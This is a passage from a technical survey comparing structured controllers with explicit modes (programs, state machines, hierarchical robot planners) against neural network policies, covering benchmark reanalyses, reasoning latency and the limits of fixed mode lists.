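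The cautious networks were faster than the program on Aalborg and both of its test tracks. A network therefore didn't have to drive as slowly as the program to avoid crashing, although this conclusion is based on only four networks.

The new comparison is unequal in a different way, because only the network received the cautious reward. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the programs would crash on new tracks too if the search could optimise them better for the training track.

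### Giving a network the program's inputs

In Karel, the grid world, the earlier comparison gave the two sides different views. Programs found by LEAPS could only test the cells next to the agent and check for markers. The main network saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network on the program's inputs plus the agent's last action. Each cell below gives the average score on the small training grids, then on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where 1 is a perfect score:

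| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Small network, program's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the program on every task. An agent that sees only its surroundings can learn a rule such as "follow the right wall", which works in a maze of any size. This rule is much harder to learn from a picture of the whole maze. The apparent advantage of programs on these tasks therefore came at least partly from their inputs.

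The new network differed from earlier ones in more than its inputs. An earlier recurrent network also saw only nearby cells, and it scored no more than 0.37 on any of the large grids. The new network was simpler, with 32 units in each hidden layer, and the researchers chose its settings from 216 combinations. They also trained it 30 times, while the older results come from five runs each. The restricted view was a disadvantage on Harvester's small grid, where the network that saw the whole grid did best.

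### Parking again

The parking task is the only one of these benchmarks in which the learned program is a state machine with explicit modes. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues, and 15 neural networks with deep Q-learning. (Their text mentions 30 of each, but the results cover 15 networks.) They tested every controller from 100 starting positions with the spacing between parked cars seen in training, and from 100 with tighter spacing.

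| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success, training spacing | 26% | 86% |
| Success, tighter spacing | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 tighter positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines' average success rate was 60 percentage points below the networks' in training and 2 points below in the test. From training to test, the state machines' rate fell by only 10 points while the networks' fell by 68, but the state machines had much less room to fall because they started so much lower.

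The bottom two rows are better evidence for modes. Two state machines solved every position in both conditions, while none of the six networks that had mastered the training positions mastered the tighter ones. If two successes were assigned at random among these eight controllers, both would go to the state machines only once in 28 times. This is useful to an engineer who trains many controllers and keeps the best, because a state machine's good training results seem to predict good results elsewhere. Getting each good machine takes about 15 training runs. The evidence is thin, since there were only eight controllers and the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

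The training signals also differed. Inala and colleagues' task only ruled out unsafe plans, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to design a reward for the network. It adds a large bonus for reaching the exit, subtracts the same amount for an unsafe action, and subtracts a little at each step based on the distance left. A different reward might have produced a better network.

### A maze that favours a program

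Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would need something that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. To illustrate this, they built a sparse maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall is no longer enough. A language model wrote and revised Python programs until, after 21 rounds, one used breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start and keeps a queue of cells to visit. This program solved every maze tested, at the training size of 20 by 20 cells and at 100 by 100. A recurrent network scored an average of 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

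This comparison has the same fault that the reanalysis found in the older ones, except that here the program has the advantage. It reads the position of every wall and the goal and plans the route before moving, while the network apparently sees only the cells around it. The program's result also comes from a single run. Breadth-first search surely generalises to larger mazes, but the experiment can't show that a network with the same map would fail.

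These results don't bear on the other reasons for structure. A short program is still easier to prove things about, regardless of its lap time. Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest that a well-chosen language could let a controller learn from less experience. Hu and colleagues report that their scheduling programs beat deep reinforcement learning after only 100 training episodes, although their method, ProRL, fits each program to the problem it is scored on.

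### Hierarchical and flat robot policies

Robot studies from 2026 compare policies with and without a high-level model that writes subtasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the same low-level policy in every version. In the flat version, this policy received the whole instruction. In a simple hierarchy, a vision-language model wrote it a new command from the camera image at fixed intervals. In the best hierarchy, the model also reasoned before each command and received a written description of the scene and lessons from earlier attempts, and a detector ended each command once the robot had carried it out.

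| Tasks | Flat | Simple hierarchy | Best hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Second simulator, other models | 43.3% | 70.0% | 83.8% |
| Real robot, fruits placed correctly | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Each of the first three rows covers five simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per task. An example of an indirect instruction is "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The simple hierarchy made no difference on short tasks but clearly helped on long ones, which is consistent with the low-level policy having learned mostly from short recordings.

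The best hierarchy had advantages unrelated to its structure. In the main simulator, it received exact contact data, showing which objects were touching, that no camera provides. It also used lessons from ten practice episodes on the same task. In a separate test on long tasks, replacing the contact data with object positions found in the image lowered the success rate from 52.4% to 47.9%, and using the image alone lowered it to 38.8%. The real robot had no contact data, but its result comes from only five trials with three fruits each.

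The rule for ending a command mattered nearly as much as having a hierarchy. On long tasks, the success rate was 57.4% with the detector, 52.4% with an eight-second timer, and 43.5% when the high-level model predicted in advance how long each command would take. Corrupting 10% of the detector's answers did no harm, but frequent false reports of success lowered performance, probably because the high-level model moved on before the robot had finished.

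A hierarchy also needs a low-level policy that follows commands. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller policy on demonstrations from the test simulator, success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to the policy becoming less responsive to changes in wording. More training on the task can therefore make a policy worse at control within a mode.

In *Beyond Flat Policies*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation closer to the one described above. Their system, HiRoC, combines a planner that writes subgoals with a low-level policy trained by reinforcement learning. On ten tasks involving different objects, removing the planner lowered success from 96% to 92.6%, or 17 more failures in 500 attempts. The researchers expected subgoals to matter less on these tasks than on long ones.

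The main comparison is harder to interpret because the systems differ in training as well as structure. The flat policy most like HiRoC's low-level policy learned only from demonstrations. HiRoC scored higher than this flat policy on long tasks (98% to 86.5%) but lower on a set of tasks with varied goals (84.4% to 90.6%). A hierarchy may therefore lower performance on some tasks even when its average is higher, but we can't tell from this table whether the structure caused the lower score.

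### The time it takes to announce a subtask

Hu and colleagues assumed that delays don't matter and tested only scenes that stay still while the robot computes its next action. In other settings, delay can be the largest drawback of an announcement. A language model generates text one token at a time, and a policy that reads its own text before acting can't act until the text is complete. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites policies that make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second with written reasoning and 3 to 4 without it on the same hardware.

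They then tested whether the policy has to write out its reasoning before it acts. On each of four benchmarks, they trained three versions of the same policy. The first never learned to write reasoning. The second wrote its reasoning and read it before acting. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but a mask hid the current text from the part of the network that produces the action.

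| Benchmark | Score, no text | Score, text read first | Score, TacitVLA | Delay, text read first | Delay, TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME (counting tasks) | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| RMBench (memory tasks) | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes) | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Simulated driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 269 ms | 127 ms |

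TacitVLA kept the benefit of the text without the delay. Learning to write the reasoning apparently improved the network's internal representations, which it could use directly to produce actions. In the driving test, TacitVLA saved 142 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels about 4.3 metres. On LIBERO-Plus, each set of movements lasts 250 milliseconds, so a real robot that read its text first would run out of movements before the next set was ready.

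On the driving and LIBERO-Plus tasks, TacitVLA need not write any text while it runs. On the other two benchmarks, the text is also a record of completed steps, and TacitVLA writes the next entry while the robot is moving. If computing an action takes $T_{\text{action}}$, writing an entry takes $T_{\text{text}}$ and carrying out the movements takes $T_{\text{move}}$, the delay is

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{text}} - T_{\text{move}}).$$

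In the counting tasks, an entry in the record took 93 milliseconds and the movements took 800 milliseconds, so the record caused no delay. The record greatly improved success in one RMBench task, which requires pressing a button a given number of times. TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for the policy without text, which had no record of its presses.

The averages cover three evaluation rounds, not three separately trained networks, so they may understate the uncertainty. The driving results are also mixed. The version that read its text drove 1.01 km per infraction, while TacitVLA and the version without text both drove 0.87 km.

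The saving has a serious drawback for an operator, because the current text doesn't affect the current action. Overwriting "yield" with "keep speed" would leave the car's next movement unchanged. Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could still write its text to help people interpret its driving. That text might match the behaviour, but it would fail the intervention test by design. Later actions do depend on the step record, so correcting an entry could affect the robot from the next decision on, though nobody has tested how reliably.

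Choosing a mode from a fixed list avoids most of the delay, because the controller doesn't have to write a sentence. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes a design of this kind that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household robotics competition. The robot had acted wrongly in some tasks because its images at the start and end were nearly identical. The team divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and added a simple classifier with about 31,000 weights to predict the current stage. A vote over several predictions filters out errors, and the policy receives the stage as an input at its next steps. The classifier was about 99% accurate on its training data. The competition result doesn't isolate the effect of the stages, but the design shows that an explicit mode can add very little delay.

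Running a slow planner and a fast controller in parallel also removes the wait, but the controller then acts on old information. Suppose the planner takes half a second to write a subtask and starts a new one every second. Just before an update, the controller is following a subtask based on an image 1.5 seconds old. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 metres per second has travelled 30 cm since that image was taken. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that slow planning and rapid correction can coexist only if their outputs remain consistent. A subtask that names the object and lets the fast controller track its position would stay valid longer than one that specifies coordinates.

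### Situations outside the list

A controller with a fixed list of modes can only respond with something on the list. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the learned low-level policy with a scripted one that carried out recognised commands almost perfectly and did nothing when it couldn't find a known verb and noun. With this scripted policy, the full high-level system succeeded about 95% of the time on difficult long tasks, while simplified versions did worse, in some cases almost never succeeding. A short list of commands was enough for these tasks, provided the high-level model used it well.

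The experiment varied the high-level model but kept the list of commands fixed, so it can't show how often a robot would need a command that isn't on the list. Chen and colleagues' robot, which could only repeat "reach for the hammer", did need one, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

None of these studies measured how much work it takes to add a mode. Adding a fourteenth mode to a list of thirteen can create 26 new transitions. The designer has to rule out those that make no sense, recheck the guards, and repeat any proof that depends on the old list.

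Kong and colleagues found that a low-level policy trained on whole instructions followed subgoals poorly at first. Reinforcement learning improved the policy, but it still followed subgoals less well than one that had first been trained on recordings labelled with subgoals. A new mode may therefore need labelled examples, even if the robot already has the necessary skill.

Designers can reduce the labelling work by using stages that carry less meaning. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the runner-up in the next year's challenge, cuts each demonstration into stages of equal length, so nobody has to mark where one subtask ends and another begins. But "stage 4 of 10" then means only that the robot is roughly a third of the way through, and a boundary may fall in the middle of a grasp.

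### Behaviour between two modes

Some situations call for a mixture of two modes. ACAS Xu can advise no turn or a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, but nothing in between. A controller without modes could output a turn of 0.75 degrees per second, but ACAS Xu could only average that rate by alternating between the two advisories, which hysteresis and minimum stays are meant to prevent.

None of these studies compared a controller that blends modes with one that must choose a single mode, so it is unknown how much this restriction reduces performance. Two earlier results suggest that it can. DiPRL's discrete program scored lower in the maze than a softened one, and HRM's options, which were only recursively optimal, made the cheetah-like robot overshoot its turning points.

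Designers can allow some mixtures without giving up explicit modes. The driving planner of Foutter and colleagues outputs two decisions, one for speed, such as "yield", and one for steering, such as "lane keeping". With four speed modes and three steering modes, designers write seven modes and get twelve combinations. A continuous target within a mode, such as an autopilot's climb rate, covers many of the remaining cases. Neither method helps when two modes require opposite actions from the same actuator, such as braking for the car ahead and accelerating to merge.
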